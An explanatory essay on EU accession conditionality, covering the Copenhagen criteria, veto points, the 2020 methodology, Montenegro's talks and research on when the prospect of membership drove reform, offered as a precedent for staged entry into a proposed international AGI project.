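# EU enlargement conditionality as a precedent for staged accession to a joint AGI project

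## What are EU enlargement conditionality and a joint AGI project?

The European Union (EU) is a group of 27 European states that share a single market, a large body of law and common institutions. Other European states may join only after meeting conditions that the existing members publish in advance. Under this policy, usually called accession conditionality, the EU offers membership, and steps towards it, only in return for stated reforms. The conditions in their present form date from 1993, and 13 countries have joined under them since 2004.

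In a proposed joint AGI project, several governments would build artificial general intelligence (AGI) together, or jointly oversee whoever builds it. AGI here means AI that can do nearly all economically useful mental work at least as well as people. The founders would have to decide which other countries could join later, and on what terms. The EU has made such decisions for decades, with mixed results, so its record is a natural place to look before designing an entry procedure.

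### Who decides on enlargement

Four bodies take part in enlargement. The European Commission is the EU's executive, and its staff assess each applicant and report on how ready it is to join. The Council of the EU, usually called "the Council", consists of ministers from all the member governments and takes the formal decisions. The European Council is a separate body, the summit of presidents and prime ministers, who settle the big political questions. Citizens elect the European Parliament directly.

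Article 49 of the Treaty on European Union, reproduced in EUR-Lex's *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union* (2016), sets out how a state joins the EU. Any European state that respects the EU's values and commits itself to promoting them may apply to the Council. The Council must decide unanimously, after consulting the Commission and obtaining the consent of the European Parliament, which requires a majority of all its members, not only those voting. The member states and the applicant set the terms of entry in an accession treaty, which each of them must ratify under its own constitution. The European Parliament's *The Enlargement of the Union* explains that this means a parliamentary vote or a referendum, depending on the country. With 27 current members, one new accession requires 28 ratifications, including the applicant's, and the applicant cannot join if any of them fails.

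The EU itself is not a party to the accession treaty. The Commission does much of the daily work with a candidate, but the member states conclude the treaty with the candidate. *The External Dimension of Joining and Leaving the EU*, a textbook chapter, uses this point to explain why accession treaties form their own category in EU law. The chapter also notes that the word "negotiation" is a little misleading, because the two sides discuss how and when the candidate will adopt EU rules, but not the content of those rules.

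The only substantive condition in the 1957 founding treaty was that the applicant be a European state. The Council rejected Morocco's application in 1987 on that ground. Yet no EU body has defined "European", and the Commission argued in 1992 that it was too early to fix the EU's frontiers. Article 49 now also contains the clause on values and refers to further conditions that the national leaders agree on. These are the Copenhagen criteria, the political, economic and legal tests that the leaders set in 1993.

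### Unanimity and the veto

When a decision requires unanimity, any single government can veto it by voting against it, but abstaining does not block it.

Ministers use a qualified majority, rather than unanimity, for about 80% of their legislative work, according to the Council of the EU's *How does the Council vote?*. A qualified majority needs at least 55% of the member states (15 of 27), representing at least 65% of the EU's population. To prevent a few large countries from blocking laws together, a blocking minority must include at least four states, according to the Council of the EU's *Qualified majority*. Germany, France and Italy together therefore cannot block an ordinary law that the other 24 states support, although Malta alone can block a new member.

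Any member state can block an applicant at many points. Member states must agree unanimously to make an applicant a candidate, and again to open talks. The talks divide EU law into more than 30 chapters, each covering one policy area, and members must agree unanimously to open chapters (singly or in groups) and to provisionally close them. Montenegro's talks cover 33 chapters. Opening and closing each one separately would take 66 decisions, and any of the 27 governments could block each decision for any reason.

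The treaties do not require most of this unanimity. In BiEPAG's *How to Overcome the Veto?*, an October 2026 article for a group of policy researchers on the Balkans, Nikolaos Tzifakis notes that the unanimity rule for intermediate steps appears only in the negotiating frameworks, the documents that govern each candidate's talks. He thinks the many veto points explain why a candidate's pace so often looks unrelated to its reforms. The Commission seems to have reached a similar view. In the same month, the enlargement commissioner, Marta Kos, proposed a qualified majority for opening and closing chapters, according to SkopjeDiem's *EC Proposes Qualified Majority for Cluster Talks* (2026). Admission would still need every government's approval under Article 49. The members would also have to agree unanimously to give up their intermediate vetoes, as Tzifakis acknowledges about his own, more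 elaborate scheme.

A single government can easily hold out, as one did in December 2025. The Council normally approves conclusions on enlargement each year. The Council of the EU's *How EU enlargement works* records that in 2025 the Danish presidency instead issued conclusions supported by 26 of the 27 member states.

### From six members to 27

The EU began as the European Economic Community, which six states founded by signing the Treaty of Rome. It has enlarged seven times since. The dates below come from the European Commission's *How enlargement positively changes the EU*.

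| Date | New members | Members afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March 1957 (treaty signed) | Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands | 6 |
| 1 January 1973 | Denmark, Ireland, the United Kingdom | 9 |
| 1 January 1981 | Greece | 10 |
| 1 January 1986 | Portugal, Spain | 12 |
| 1 January 1995 | Austria, Finland, Sweden | 15 |
| 1 May 2004 | Cyprus, Czechia, Estonia, Hungary, Latvia, Lithuania, Malta, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia | 25 |
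| 1 January 2007 | Bulgaria, Romania | 27 |
| 1 July 2013 | Croatia | 28 |

The United Kingdom left the EU on 31 January 2020, which brought the number of member states back to 27. Together they have over 450 million citizens. No country has joined since Croatia.

The 2004 round was the largest by number of countries, and eight of the ten entrants had been under communist rule until about 1989. The EU built most of its system of accession conditions for this round, largely during the 1990s, and added to that system for later entrants. Bulgaria and Romania had reformed too slowly to join in 2004, and after they joined, the EU kept monitoring their courts and their efforts against corruption. Croatia then negotiated under stricter rules that EU leaders had agreed in December 2006. The European Parliament's fact sheet credits the earlier entries of Greece, Portugal and Spain with consolidating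 democracy there. That may well be right, though the Parliament is part of the EU and so is not an independent judge of its policy.

The European Commission's *Candidate countries and potential candidates* lists ten countries currently waiting to join the EU: Albania, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia, Kosovo, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Serbia, Turkey and Ukraine. All are candidates except Kosovo, which the Commission still classes as a potential candidate.

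The candidates are at very different stages. Montenegro, which began talks in 2012, is furthest ahead and had provisionally closed 25 of its 33 chapters by 19 November 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *Montenegro nears EU accession goal as two more negotiation chapters closed* (2026). Albania began talks in 2022 and Moldova and Ukraine in 2024, and all four have moved fast this year. When Kos presented the Commission's annual assessment in November, she called 2026 the biggest advance in 25 years and counted 61 chapters opened or completed since January, according to Meireles (2026) in *Moldávia apontada como exemplo, Montenegro perto da meta*. The New Union Post's *The month of truth for historic 2026 of EU accession is here* (2026) put the possible total at 103 by the end of December. Chapter counts measure procedure, though, and a provisionally closed chapter stays provisional until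 the whole negotiation is finished.

The other six have made little progress. The same Commission assessment, as summarised in The Brussels Times' *EU candidates accelerate, but stark contrasts persist in accession progress* (2026), found no substantive progress in Serbia's talks over the past year. North Macedonia had still not passed constitutional amendments it had promised. Bosnia and Herzegovina was "increasingly disengaging", and a long institutional crisis had stalled reform in Kosovo. Turkey's talks have been at a standstill since 2018. The Commission described Georgia as a candidate "in name only".

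Iceland applied to join the EU in 2009, but its accession talks stopped in 2013 after a government opposed to membership took office. On 29 August 2026, its voters rejected restarting the talks by 52.8% to 47.2%, on a turnout of 82.5%, and the prime minister said her government would not pursue them, according to Xinhua's *Icelandic gov't not to pursue further EU accession talks* (2026).

### A joint AGI project and its accession problem

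The fullest recent description of such a project is *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. The note defines an international AGI project as one that the governments of several countries sponsor and meaningfully oversee. It counts a system as AGI only if the system can do essentially all the economically useful tasks that humans can do, and do them more cheaply than human workers at any level of expertise. Its author calls the note a work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong.

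No joint AGI project appears to exist as of December 2026. Forethought's January note discussed the idea only as a proposal, which might need a sudden change in political sentiment before governments took it up. Early private talks between governments are harder to rule out.

Governments that started a joint AGI project would have good reasons to keep the group small. A handful of states can agree on terms faster than a hundred can. They can also better guard secrets, above all the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. Anyone who copied the weights would have the system. Forethought judges a project run by a coalition more feasible than one run by the United Nations, but less legitimate and less likely to include China, whose exclusion could lead to a race or to open conflict.

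Keeping the group small creates a problem with the countries left out. A government that expects others to build AGI first, and to gain overwhelming power from it, has reason to fear for its independence. It might start a rival programme and cut corners on safety to catch up, or try to steal the weights. Forethought lists cyber attacks, strikes on data centres and war among the threats that some countries could make if the United States went ahead alone, and nothing obvious would stop an excluded country from making the same threats against a coalition. A milder reaction is distrust, since the outsiders had no hand in the rules and may suspect that the founders wrote them to suit themselves. Forethought concedes that its suggested list of founding members is unrepresentative, and unjust to most of the world's population.

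One answer is to promise entry later. The founders publish conditions, for instance that a country stop training the most advanced AI systems on its own, and admit whoever meets them. Entry could come in steps, each adding rights and duties before full membership, an arrangement known in the EU debate as staged accession. But the applicant has to give something up early for a later reward, and the founders may change their minds in between. If the applicant doubts that the reward will come, it has no reason to stop racing. If the founders admit it before it has really met the conditions, they give a possible rival access to what they were trying to protect. This accession problem is close to the one EU members and candidates have faced since the 1990s, apart from the danger of the technology.

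### How far the comparison reaches

The EU record is useful because many governments received much the same offer and responded differently. Montenegro and Serbia formed a single state until 2006. Montenegro began accession talks in 2012 and Serbia in January 2014. Montenegro now has eight negotiating chapters left to close, while Serbia's talks have stalled. Comparing such cases lets us ask which incentives moved governments, what people in power stood to lose from the reforms, and how much it mattered whether they believed the EU would keep its word. This pair alone proves little, since Serbia also has an unresolved dispute with Kosovo that Montenegro does not. About two dozen cases over thirty years allow firmer conclusions, though countries that wanted to reform anyway were probably also the keenest to apply.

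The EU's enlargement record cannot be used to estimate the odds that an AGI project would succeed. Accession is slow, and Montenegro has negotiated for 14 years without yet joining, while Forethought thinks that the ability to pause AI development for even a few months at a time could be hugely valuable. The benefits of membership also differ. A candidate can inspect the single market before it applies, and existing members mostly do not lose their access when another country gains it. AGI would be a source of power over other states, including military power, and each new member might dilute the founders' share of control. The EU has also never had to win over an applicant as strong as itself, as an AGI coalition could have to do with China.

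Staying out of a joint AGI project might be less comfortable than staying out of the EU. Iceland's voters turned down accession talks on a Saturday, and by Sunday the prime minister was exchanging messages with the president of the European Council, confident that the relationship would remain strong. A country without such a comfortable alternative could be far more willing to accept conditions than any EU candidate has been, or far more determined to stop the project altogether, and we can't tell which from the history of enlargement.

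## How does a country join the EU, step by step?

EU leaders set the conditions for membership in a single paragraph, at a summit in Copenhagen on 21 and 22 June 1993. The European Council (1993) agreed that the countries of Central and Eastern Europe with association agreements could join if they wished, each as soon as it could take on the obligations of membership. The leaders set no dates and attached no numbers to the conditions. Much of the procedure added since then is an attempt to turn that paragraph into tests a government can pass or fail.

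### The Copenhagen criteria

The EU now applies the same criteria to every applicant.

| Condition | The 1993 wording | What an assessor can look up | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political | "stability of institutions guaranteeing democracy, the rule of law, human rights", and the protection of minorities | Whether the constitution and laws contain these guarantees | Whether courts and officials honour them, and will go on doing so |
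| Economic | "a functioning market economy" and the capacity "to cope with competitive pressure and market forces within the Union" | Statistics on prices, trade and debt | Whether local firms would survive competition they have not yet faced |
| Legal | "ability to take on the obligations of membership", including the aims of political, economic and monetary union | Whether national laws match EU law | Whether the administration can apply those laws |
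| The EU's own readiness | "capacity to absorb new members, while maintaining the momentum of European integration" | Very little | Whether a larger EU could still take decisions and pay its bills |

Only the legal condition allows much line-by-line checking. A new member must adopt the whole body of EU law, known as the acquis, and an assessor can compare national statutes with the corresponding EU rules. The political condition requires "stability", which is partly a forecast, and the economic condition also requires a forecast. EU leaders called the EU's own readiness an important consideration too, but a candidate country cannot satisfy it through its own reforms.

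This mixture matters because member governments vote on the result. A government can always find grounds for waiting another year, whether it has honest doubts about a candidate's courts or wants to hold the candidate back for some other reason, and outsiders find it hard to tell which.

### From application to the start of talks

The applicant writes to the Council, which asks the Commission for an opinion. The Commission sends the applicant a long questionnaire, studies the answers and recommends whether to make the country a candidate. The member governments then decide unanimously. Most Western Balkan countries waited between one and six years from application to candidate status, according to Cenusa's *Upgrading EU Enlargement Methodology*.

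The European Commission's *Steps towards joining* explains that once a country is a candidate, all the member states' governments must agree on a negotiating framework before negotiations can start. The talks then take place in an intergovernmental conference, where ministers and ambassadors from the member states meet the candidate's representatives.

### Screening and grading one chapter

Before a chapter opens, the Commission compares the candidate's laws with the acquis in that area, a process called screening. The European Commission's *What is the Screening Process and how does it work?* (2022) divides screening into two sessions. In the explanatory session on taxation (chapter 16), for example, Commission staff go through EU tax law and describe the administration a country needs to apply it. In the bilateral session, the candidate's officials present their tax laws, tax office and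 plans for closing the gaps.

Some requirements can be checked in minutes. For example, EU law requires a standard rate of value added tax of at least 15%, and the candidate's rate is in its statute book. It takes much longer to find out whether the tax office could collect that tax on trade across open borders and exchange data reliably with 27 other administrations. At this stage the Commission also depends a good deal on what the candidate's own officials tell it.

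The Commission then writes a screening report on how prepared the country is on each chapter, what the country plans to do, and which issues are most likely to cause trouble in the talks. The Commission also recommends either opening talks directly or setting opening benchmarks, which are tests the candidate must pass first. The Council decides, again by unanimity.

After screening, the Commission gives each chapter two grades in its annual reports. One describes the level of preparation, from "early stage" through "some level of preparation", "moderately prepared" and "good level of preparation" to "well advanced". The other describes progress over the past year, from "backsliding" to "very good progress". The two grades are more informative together, since a country can remain "moderately prepared" for many years while making no progress. The grades have no automatic effect, and ministers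 can cite or ignore them when they vote.

### Benchmarks, closure and the treaty

Once a chapter is ready to open, the candidate submits its negotiating position and the member states adopt a common one. For most chapters, the common position contains closing benchmarks, which the candidate must meet before talks in that area can finish. For the two rule-of-law chapters, 23 (judiciary and fundamental rights) and 24 (justice, freedom and security), the EU first sets interim benchmarks and adds closing benchmarks only after the candidate has met the interim ones. When Ukraine opened its first group of chapters, the EU set interim benchmarks for chapters 23 and 24 and for the group as a whole, according to *EU and Ukraine open first accession negotiations cluster*, a notice from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS).

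A chapter closes provisionally when every member government is satisfied with the candidate's progress in that field. Once all the chapters have closed, the two sides finish the accession treaty, which contains the terms of entry, the financial arrangements, and any transitional periods or safeguard clauses. The Commission gives a final opinion, the European Parliament consents, and the governments sign.

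Once the accession treaty is signed, the candidate is an "acceding country". It may comment on draft EU proposals and send observers to EU bodies, where they can speak but not vote. It becomes a member on the date set in the treaty, provided all the ratifications are complete by then.

### The 2020 methodology

By early 2020, accession talks were moving slowly. That February, prompted mainly by France, the European Commission proposed new rules in *Enhancing the accession process* (2020). The member states endorsed them in March, according to the Commission's *Commission assesses and sets out reform priorities* (2020). The most visible change was to group 33 chapters into six clusters.

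| Cluster | Number of chapters | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentals | 5 | Judiciary, public procurement, statistics |
| Internal market | 9 | Free movement of goods, competition policy |
| Competitiveness and inclusive growth | 8 | Taxation, customs union |
| Green agenda and sustainable connectivity | 4 | Energy, environment and climate change |
| Resources, agriculture and cohesion | 5 | Food safety, fisheries |
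| External relations | 2 | Foreign, security and defence policy |

Chapters 34 (institutions) and 35 ("other issues") are outside the clusters. The fundamentals cluster also includes the economic criteria, the functioning of democratic institutions and public administration reform. These three have no chapter numbers, presumably because there is little EU law to compare a candidate's arrangements with.

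During screening, the EU and the candidate agree on the most important reforms in each cluster of chapters. Once the candidate has made enough progress on them, all the chapters in the cluster open together. The Commission hoped that well-prepared chapters could then close within about a year.

The fundamentals cluster opens first and closes last. To open it, the candidate must produce a roadmap for reforming its courts and fighting corruption, and another for its democratic institutions and administration. No chapter in any cluster may close until the candidate has met the interim benchmarks on the rule of law. Governments find it easier to adopt food safety rules than to let prosecutors investigate ministers, so the EU keeps the easier chapters open until the candidate has made progress on the harder reforms.

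The Commission also wanted a "stronger political steer". Ministers would meet each candidate after the annual reports to plan the next year, member states would send their own experts to monitor reforms on the ground, and candidates might attend important EU meetings as observers. This gives reformers more attention from decision-makers, but it also gives member governments more chances to raise their own disputes. The communication said that no party should misuse outstanding issues in the accession process, but it provided no penalty for a member state that did.

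Rewards and penalties were also supposed to become clearer. A candidate that reformed would receive more money and earlier access to parts of the EU market and to EU programmes. The penalties, which the Commission called reversibility, would apply if a candidate stagnated or slid back. The EU could then suspend the talks in some areas or entirely, reopen closed chapters, cut funding (except to civil society) or withdraw market access.

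Its communication suggested that governments might approve such penalties by reverse qualified majority, under which a proposal passes unless a qualified majority votes against it. Cenusa instead describes a threshold of 14 of the 27 governments. The communication promised simplified procedures only "whenever relevant", so it is unclear whether either rule would bind the Council. If one did, sending a candidate backwards would take fewer votes than letting it advance.

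### How many times can one member say no?

Grouping chapters into clusters should have reduced the number of vetoes, since six decisions to open clusters replace 33 to open chapters. But each chapter still closes separately, so opening and closing together take 39 decisions. Candidate status, the negotiating framework, the interim benchmarks, the final decision to admit and the ratifications add at least five more, for a minimum of 44.

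Published counts are higher. *Reining in the Enlargement Vetoes* (2025), by the Belgrade think tank CEP, finds at least 49 opportunities for each member state to use a veto, or 1,323 across all 27. *EU adopts negotiating frameworks for Ukraine and Moldova*, by the Swedish research centre SCEEUS, counts more than 70 steps for agreeing on chapter benchmarks alone. Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, puts the total at over 150. The counts probably differ because the organisations define a decision differently. For example, setting a benchmark and later agreeing that the candidate has met it can be one step or two.

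IEP Berlin's *A Europe that acts* (2026) argues that the requirement for unanimity has spread since 2004 to nearly every procedural step, well beyond what the negotiating frameworks envisaged, and that the 2020 methodology reinforced the trend. If that is right, the 2020 methodology, which was meant to make the process more predictable for candidates, also entrenched one of the main sources of unpredictability.

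### Has the EU ever reversed a candidate's progress?

The EU appears never to have reopened a closed chapter as a penalty for backsliding, but for most of the time since 2020 it had very few to reopen. Cenusa counted three closed chapters in Montenegro in 2023, and Serbia and Turkey had closed three between them.

The EU has used some of the milder tools, mostly outside the 2020 rules. It froze parts of Turkey's talks as early as 2006. The Brussels Times reports that the Commission describes Georgia's accession process as "de facto halted", but Georgia had never begun negotiations, so there were no chapters to suspend. The EU also restricted funding for Kosovo in 2023, after tensions in its mostly Serb north. The Commission has since lifted those measures and resumed the aid. This shows that the EU can withdraw a penalty it has imposed, although Kosovo is only a potential candidate and the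 penalty concerned a security crisis more than accession reforms.

The veto may explain why formal reversal has never been used. Any member government unhappy with a candidate can block its next step by withholding consent, without anyone having to propose a sanction, justify it or win a vote. A blocked candidate keeps the chapters it has closed, but it may not know whether it is being punished, what for, or what would end the punishment. This is nearly the opposite of the clear consequences the Commission intended.

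### Montenegro from 2012 to 2026

Montenegro began its talks under the older rules, and agreed in 2020 to work with the new ones.

| Date | Stage | Chapters provisionally closed |
|---|---|---|
| 29 June 2012 | Talks begin | 0 |
| June 2020 | The last of the 33 chapters opens | 3 |
| Autumn 2023 | Little movement | 3 |
| June 2024 | Montenegro meets the interim benchmarks on the rule of law | 3 |
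| November 2025 | Annual enlargement package | 7 |
| 30 June 2026 | Commission proposes the financial terms of entry | 16 |
| 4 November 2026 | Annual enlargement package | 21 |
| 6 November 2026 | Goods and food safety close | 23 |
| 19 November 2026 | Taxation and regional policy close | 25 |

The start date and the June 2026 total come from the European Commission's *Commission presents financial package for Montenegro's EU accession* (2026), which also records that member states set up a group in May to draft the accession treaty. The Brussels Times' *EU Enlargement* gives the count for November 2025. The Council of the EU's *Enlargement* (2026), a notice of 12 October, reports the closing of three chapters, on economic and monetary policy, statistics, and social policy. The Council's notices of 6 and 19 November cover the last two rows.

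Montenegro closed three chapters in its first eleven years of talks and 22 in the next three, 18 of them in about the last twelve months. The interim benchmarks explain part of the acceleration. Until Montenegro met them in June 2024, work on other chapters could pile up without any closing, and the backlog could then clear. Closure dates are therefore a poor guide to when reforms happened, and a chapter that closed this autumn may rest on laws that parliament passed years ago. The member states also now want a success, which helps. It is difficult to say how much of the acceleration comes from Montenegro and how much from the member states.

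The October closures show that statistics closed before taxation or food safety, even though it belongs to the fundamentals cluster, which is supposed to be "closed last". The rule seems to keep the cluster as a whole open until the end, and above all the rule of law, rather than every chapter within it.

The New Union Post's *Montenegro inches forward in nail-biting EU negotiations* (2026) counted ten chapters left after 19 November, rather than eight, and described the country as slightly behind the Commission's schedule. The two figures agree if the ten include chapters 34 and 35. Montenegro would have to close the remaining chapters in about six weeks to finish by the end of the year. If it does, it could become the 28th member in 2028, according to Stepanenko's Radio Svoboda report, *ЄС готує дорожні карти для найбільш просунутих країн-кандидатів*.

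### The November 2026 package and its roadmaps

The Commission publishes its annual reports together as an enlargement package. This year's came out on 4 November, and the European Commission's *2026 Enlargement Package shows that reform commitment delivers progress towards EU membership* (2026) presents it as both a review of the past year and a list of priorities for the next. The package introduced one-year "indicative roadmaps" for Montenegro, Albania, Moldova and Ukraine, which the New Union Post's *2026 Enlargement Package to include four accession roadmaps* (2026) had described in advance as conditions with indicative timelines.

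The Commission had already promised in 2020 to tell candidates in each annual package which clusters or chapters might open or close in the coming year, and what they still had to do. The roadmaps add a timetable for the four countries furthest ahead.

The four are at different stages. The Commission thought Montenegro could close all its remaining chapters by the end of 2026 if the member states agreed. Albania has opened its last cluster and was the second country, after Montenegro, to meet the interim benchmarks on the rule of law, as WeBalkans' *Albania one step closer to the EU after meeting fundamentals benchmarks* reports. That allowed it to start closing chapters, and The Brussels Times says four are in line for closure. In the year under review, Albania also saw its largest civic mobilisation since the end of communist rule.

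Moldova and Ukraine had each opened four clusters in the past year, and the Commission judged that both had met the conditions for the other two. Under Ukraine's roadmap, talks in seven areas would finish during 2027, with no date given for joining. Moldova's roadmap is more ambitious, according to *Єврокомісія не вказує дати вступу для України з амбітнішою картою для Молдови* (2026), a report by the Ukrainian news agency UNN based on Politico. Ukraine itself aims to complete the negotiations by the end of 2028, a target the Commission calls ambitious, according to UNN's *Єврокомісія розкрила "амбітну" ціль України завершити переговори про вступ* (2026).

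Ukraine's parliament is responsible for much of what the country must do. Zoria (2026), in *Brussels’ new roadmap puts Moldova ahead of Russia-attacked Ukraine*, reports that progress under the plan depends on court and anti-corruption reforms that deputies must pass while Russian attacks continue. The Commission found that Ukraine's specialised anti-corruption bodies were working "overall independently and effectively", but it still wants Ukraine to meet the interim benchmarks and do more on national minorities.

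A roadmap sets out what a government should do next and roughly when, which helps a prime minister who needs to persuade a parliament. It does not bind the member states, so any one of them could still veto a candidate that had completed every step on time.

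## When did the prospect of membership change what candidates did?

A government that follows its roadmap reforms before it receives the reward, which other governments may later withhold. Some candidates have reformed anyway, while others never have. Most research on why they differ starts from the external incentives model, which the political scientists Frank Schimmelfennig and Ulrich Sedelmeier developed to explain the 2004 enlargement. According to the model, a government adopts EU rules when it expects the reward to outweigh the reform's drawbacks at home.

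### The external incentives model

*The Europeanization of Eastern Europe* (Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier 2017) treats accession as a bargain. The EU sets the conditions and the reward, and the candidate accepts or refuses. If the candidate refuses, the EU usually withholds the reward without adding a punishment.

Candidates respond more to money and voting power than to praise, and more to immediate rewards than to distant ones. Membership is the biggest reward the EU can offer, but it is usually years away. Clear conditions also help, because a government that does not know exactly what the EU wants tends to delay, do too little or do the wrong thing.

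The candidate also has to believe that the EU will admit it if it complies and keep it out if it does not. A reason to believe one can be a reason to doubt the other. In 2016 the Western Balkan countries did almost 75% of their trade with the EU but supplied only about 1% of its imports. The EU could easily manage without them, which made its threat to exclude them believable but could also make them doubt that it would bother to admit them.

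The EU loses leverage as accession talks advance, because it has by then invested years of work and the candidate grows surer of entry. Schimmelfennig and Scholtz (2007) pointed out in *EU Democracy Promotion in the European Neighborhood* that the EU had not broken off any accession talks since French president Charles de Gaulle vetoed British entry in 1963.

Adoption costs, the other side of the bargain, are what the government loses at home by complying. It might lose an election, a coalition partner, its hold over the courts or the income from corruption. Adoption costs are higher when parties or interest groups can block a reform, or when the civil service is weak. They can be lower than they look when a government privately wants a reform, because it can push the reform through and blame the EU.

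### The bargain as an inequality

Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier state the model in words, but one line captures most of it. A government complies if

p × d^t × R > C

Here p is the government's estimate of the chance that the EU will admit the country once it has complied, and t is the number of years until entry. The yearly discount factor d is below 1 and shrinks the reward for each year of waiting. R is the value of membership to the government, and C is the burden of the reforms, which the government bears now.

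Suppose, for illustration, that the reward R is 100, the cost of complying C is 30 and the yearly discount factor d is 0.9. A ten-year wait shrinks the reward to about 35, so the government complies only if it puts its chance of admission above 0.86. A four-year wait shrinks the reward to about 66, and any chance above 0.46 is enough. If the cost doubles to 60, the government won't comply with a ten-year wait even if admission is certain, and with a four-year wait it complies only if it puts its chance above 0.91.

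| Cost of reform now | Chance of admission needed, four-year wait | Chance needed, ten-year wait |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | Above 0.46 | Above 0.86 |
| 60 | Above 0.91 | Even certainty is not enough |

At a cost of 30, a government certain of admission would still refuse if entry were more than about 11 years away. But only the remaining years count, which may be one reason candidates speed up near the end, as Montenegro has.

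Politicians also differ in how much they discount the future. A prime minister who expects to lose office soon might have d = 0.7. A four-year wait would then reduce the reward to 24, so even a fully credible promise would not cover a cost of 30. Jacoby (2011), reviewing research on post-communist reform, lists lengthening politicians' time horizons as one of the three main functions of outside actors.

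The inequality leaves out the threat of exclusion. To add it, let q be the government's estimate of its chance of getting in without complying. Reform then improves its chances only by p − q, so it complies if (p − q) × d^t × R > C. With a four-year wait and p = 0.9, a government that sees no way in without reform expects to gain about 59, which is more than the C of 30, so it complies. If it thinks it has an even chance of getting in regardless, the expected gain falls to about 26, and it does not comply. Poland may have reasoned like this. According to Haughton, in *When Does the EU Make a Difference?*, it was particularly stubborn once its talks had begun, partly because it believed that the EU would not enlarge without it.

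### Persuasion and imitation

Governments may also adopt EU rules for reasons other than incentives. In the social learning model, they come to think the rules are right and accept the EU's authority to set them. If this were the main cause, patient argument should change policy without any offer of membership. In the lesson-drawing model, a government with a problem at home copies a solution that works abroad. If lesson-drawing were the main cause, reform should follow the government's own needs rather than the EU's timetable.

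Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier first tested the three models in collaborative comparative case studies, which they reported in *Governance by conditionality* (2004) and a 2005 book. The cases covered many policy areas across the Central and Eastern European candidates. Before the EU offered membership, these countries adopted few EU rules, and did so selectively. Afterwards, the EU's conditions became the main reason they adopted rules. The most important factor was whether candidates believed both the EU's promise of membership and its threat to withhold it. How much a government stood to lose by complying mattered mainly for political conditions, such as those on democracy, and the clarity of the EU's requirements mattered for technical rules. Persuasion and imitation influenced candidates mainly where the EU had not made adopting a rule a condition of membership.

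That strongly supported the model, but nearly all the cases were countries with some prospect of joining. The cases also left open whether the offer of membership could overcome serious resistance at home. *International Actors on the Domestic Scene* (Kelley 2004) tested this directly.

### Kelley's test on minority rights

Kelley studied laws on citizenship, language and education for ethnic minorities in Latvia, Estonia, Slovakia and Romania. She divided the years from 1991 to 1999 into 64 cases, each covering one issue under one government, and interviewed 76 officials, politicians and experts. Of the three organisations pressing for change, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) could only argue, because the four countries already belonged to it. The EU and the Council of Europe, a separate human rights body, could also make membership depend on a particular law.

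| What the organisations did | Law met international standards | Partly met them | Did not meet them | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did not get involved | 2 | 2 | 16 | 20 |
| Used persuasion only | 2 | 5 | 18 | 25 |
| Added a membership condition | 14 | 2 | 3 | 19 |

Persuasion alone worked hardly better than saying nothing. With a membership condition, 14 of 19 cases ended in a law that met the standards. Domestic opposition was strong in 12 of the 19 cases with a condition and 15 of the 25 with persuasion alone, nearly the same share, so the organisations do not seem to have saved their conditions for easier cases. When opposition was strong, seven of the 12 cases with a condition produced a law that met the standards, compared with none of the 15 with persuasion alone. In Kelley's statistical model, the chance of success against strong opposition is 57% with a condition and 3% without.

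The timing of Estonia's citizenship reform also suggests that the prospect of membership mattered. From 1992 the OSCE urged Estonia to let stateless children become citizens, but as late as spring 1997 the prime minister refused to change the principles of the citizenship law. In July 1997 the Commission took up the OSCE's demand in its report on Estonia's readiness for membership. That December, a few days before EU leaders were to choose which countries to invite to accession talks, the Estonian government decided to discuss amendments. Parliament rejected the changes twice before passing them in December 1998, a month after the Commission called the delay regrettable in another report.

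This is probably the best evidence that the offer of membership changed policy, because the country and the issue stay the same while the incentive changes. However, Kelley coded the outcomes herself from her own case studies, and the 64 cases come from only four countries, so they are not fully independent. The organisations also always combined membership conditions with persuasion, so nobody knows how well conditions alone would have worked. She thinks the conditions gave governments a reason to act and the persuasion shaped the laws, with governments left some room to work out their own solutions. Some of the successes, including Latvia's removal of strict quotas on naturalisation in 1994, came from the Council of Europe's conditions rather than the EU's.

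### The panel of 36 countries

Schimmelfennig and Scholtz studied a wider group of 36 countries around the EU, from Central Europe to North Africa. For each year from 1988 to 2000, they recorded what the EU was offering each country and how believable the offer was. They compared this with the country's political rights score four years later, which allowed time for an election. The scores came from a seven-point scale by Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political freedom. Rich countries tend to be more democratic anyway, so the analysis also accounted for income, life expectancy, trade with the EU and the number of democratic neighbours.

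In the simplest version of the analysis, countries with a credible offer of membership scored about three points higher than countries that the EU offered nothing tangible. Weaker offers had less reliable effects. The published article, *EU Democracy Promotion in the European Neighbourhood* (Schimmelfennig and Scholtz 2008), covers the years up to 2004 and again finds strong effects where the EU offered membership in return for political reform.

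Three points would cover half the distance from dictatorship to full democracy, but this estimate probably overstates the effect of offering membership because it combines differences between countries with changes within each country over time. An estimate based only on changes within each country is about 1.2 points. That is still substantial, and it is more relevant to a government deciding whether to offer membership.

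The panel gives weaker support to the idea that credibility is crucial. In the simplest model, a doubtful offer of membership was associated with 3.1 points and a credible one with 3.2. The gap was wider in the preferred model, but its coefficients are hard to interpret. With civil liberties in place of political rights, only the credible offer kept a clear effect. The size of the reward therefore seems to have mattered a great deal, but the panel leaves some doubt about how much more a credible offer achieved than a doubtful one.

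### Slovakia before and after 1998

Haughton finds that Slovakia's exclusion from detailed EU membership talks hardly affected its government's policy, although textbooks often use the country to demonstrate the EU's power. Vladimír Mečiar's government of 1994 to 1998 wanted membership but harassed its opponents. The EU sent formal diplomatic protests in 1994 and 1995. In December 1997 EU leaders decided to start detailed talks with only six of the 11 applicants, excluding Slovakia, as The Slovak Spectator's *Slovakia shunted off EU fast track* (1997) reported. Mečiar's campaign against the country's president, one of his main rivals, grew more intense.

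Mečiar lost power the following autumn. The opposition won 93 of the 150 seats in parliament (European Voice, 1998), and Mikuláš Dzurinda became prime minister. *Slovakia off EU entry roster until 2000* (Remiaš, 1998) reported that EU leaders still made him wait for a fresh assessment at the end of 1999. Parliament passed a law on minority languages in July 1999, and that December Slovakia was invited to open talks, which Dzurinda called "a historical milestone" (The Slovak Spectator, 1999). Three months after the Commission criticised Slovakia's courts and its efforts against corruption in November 2000, parliament adopted the largest constitutional amendment since independence.

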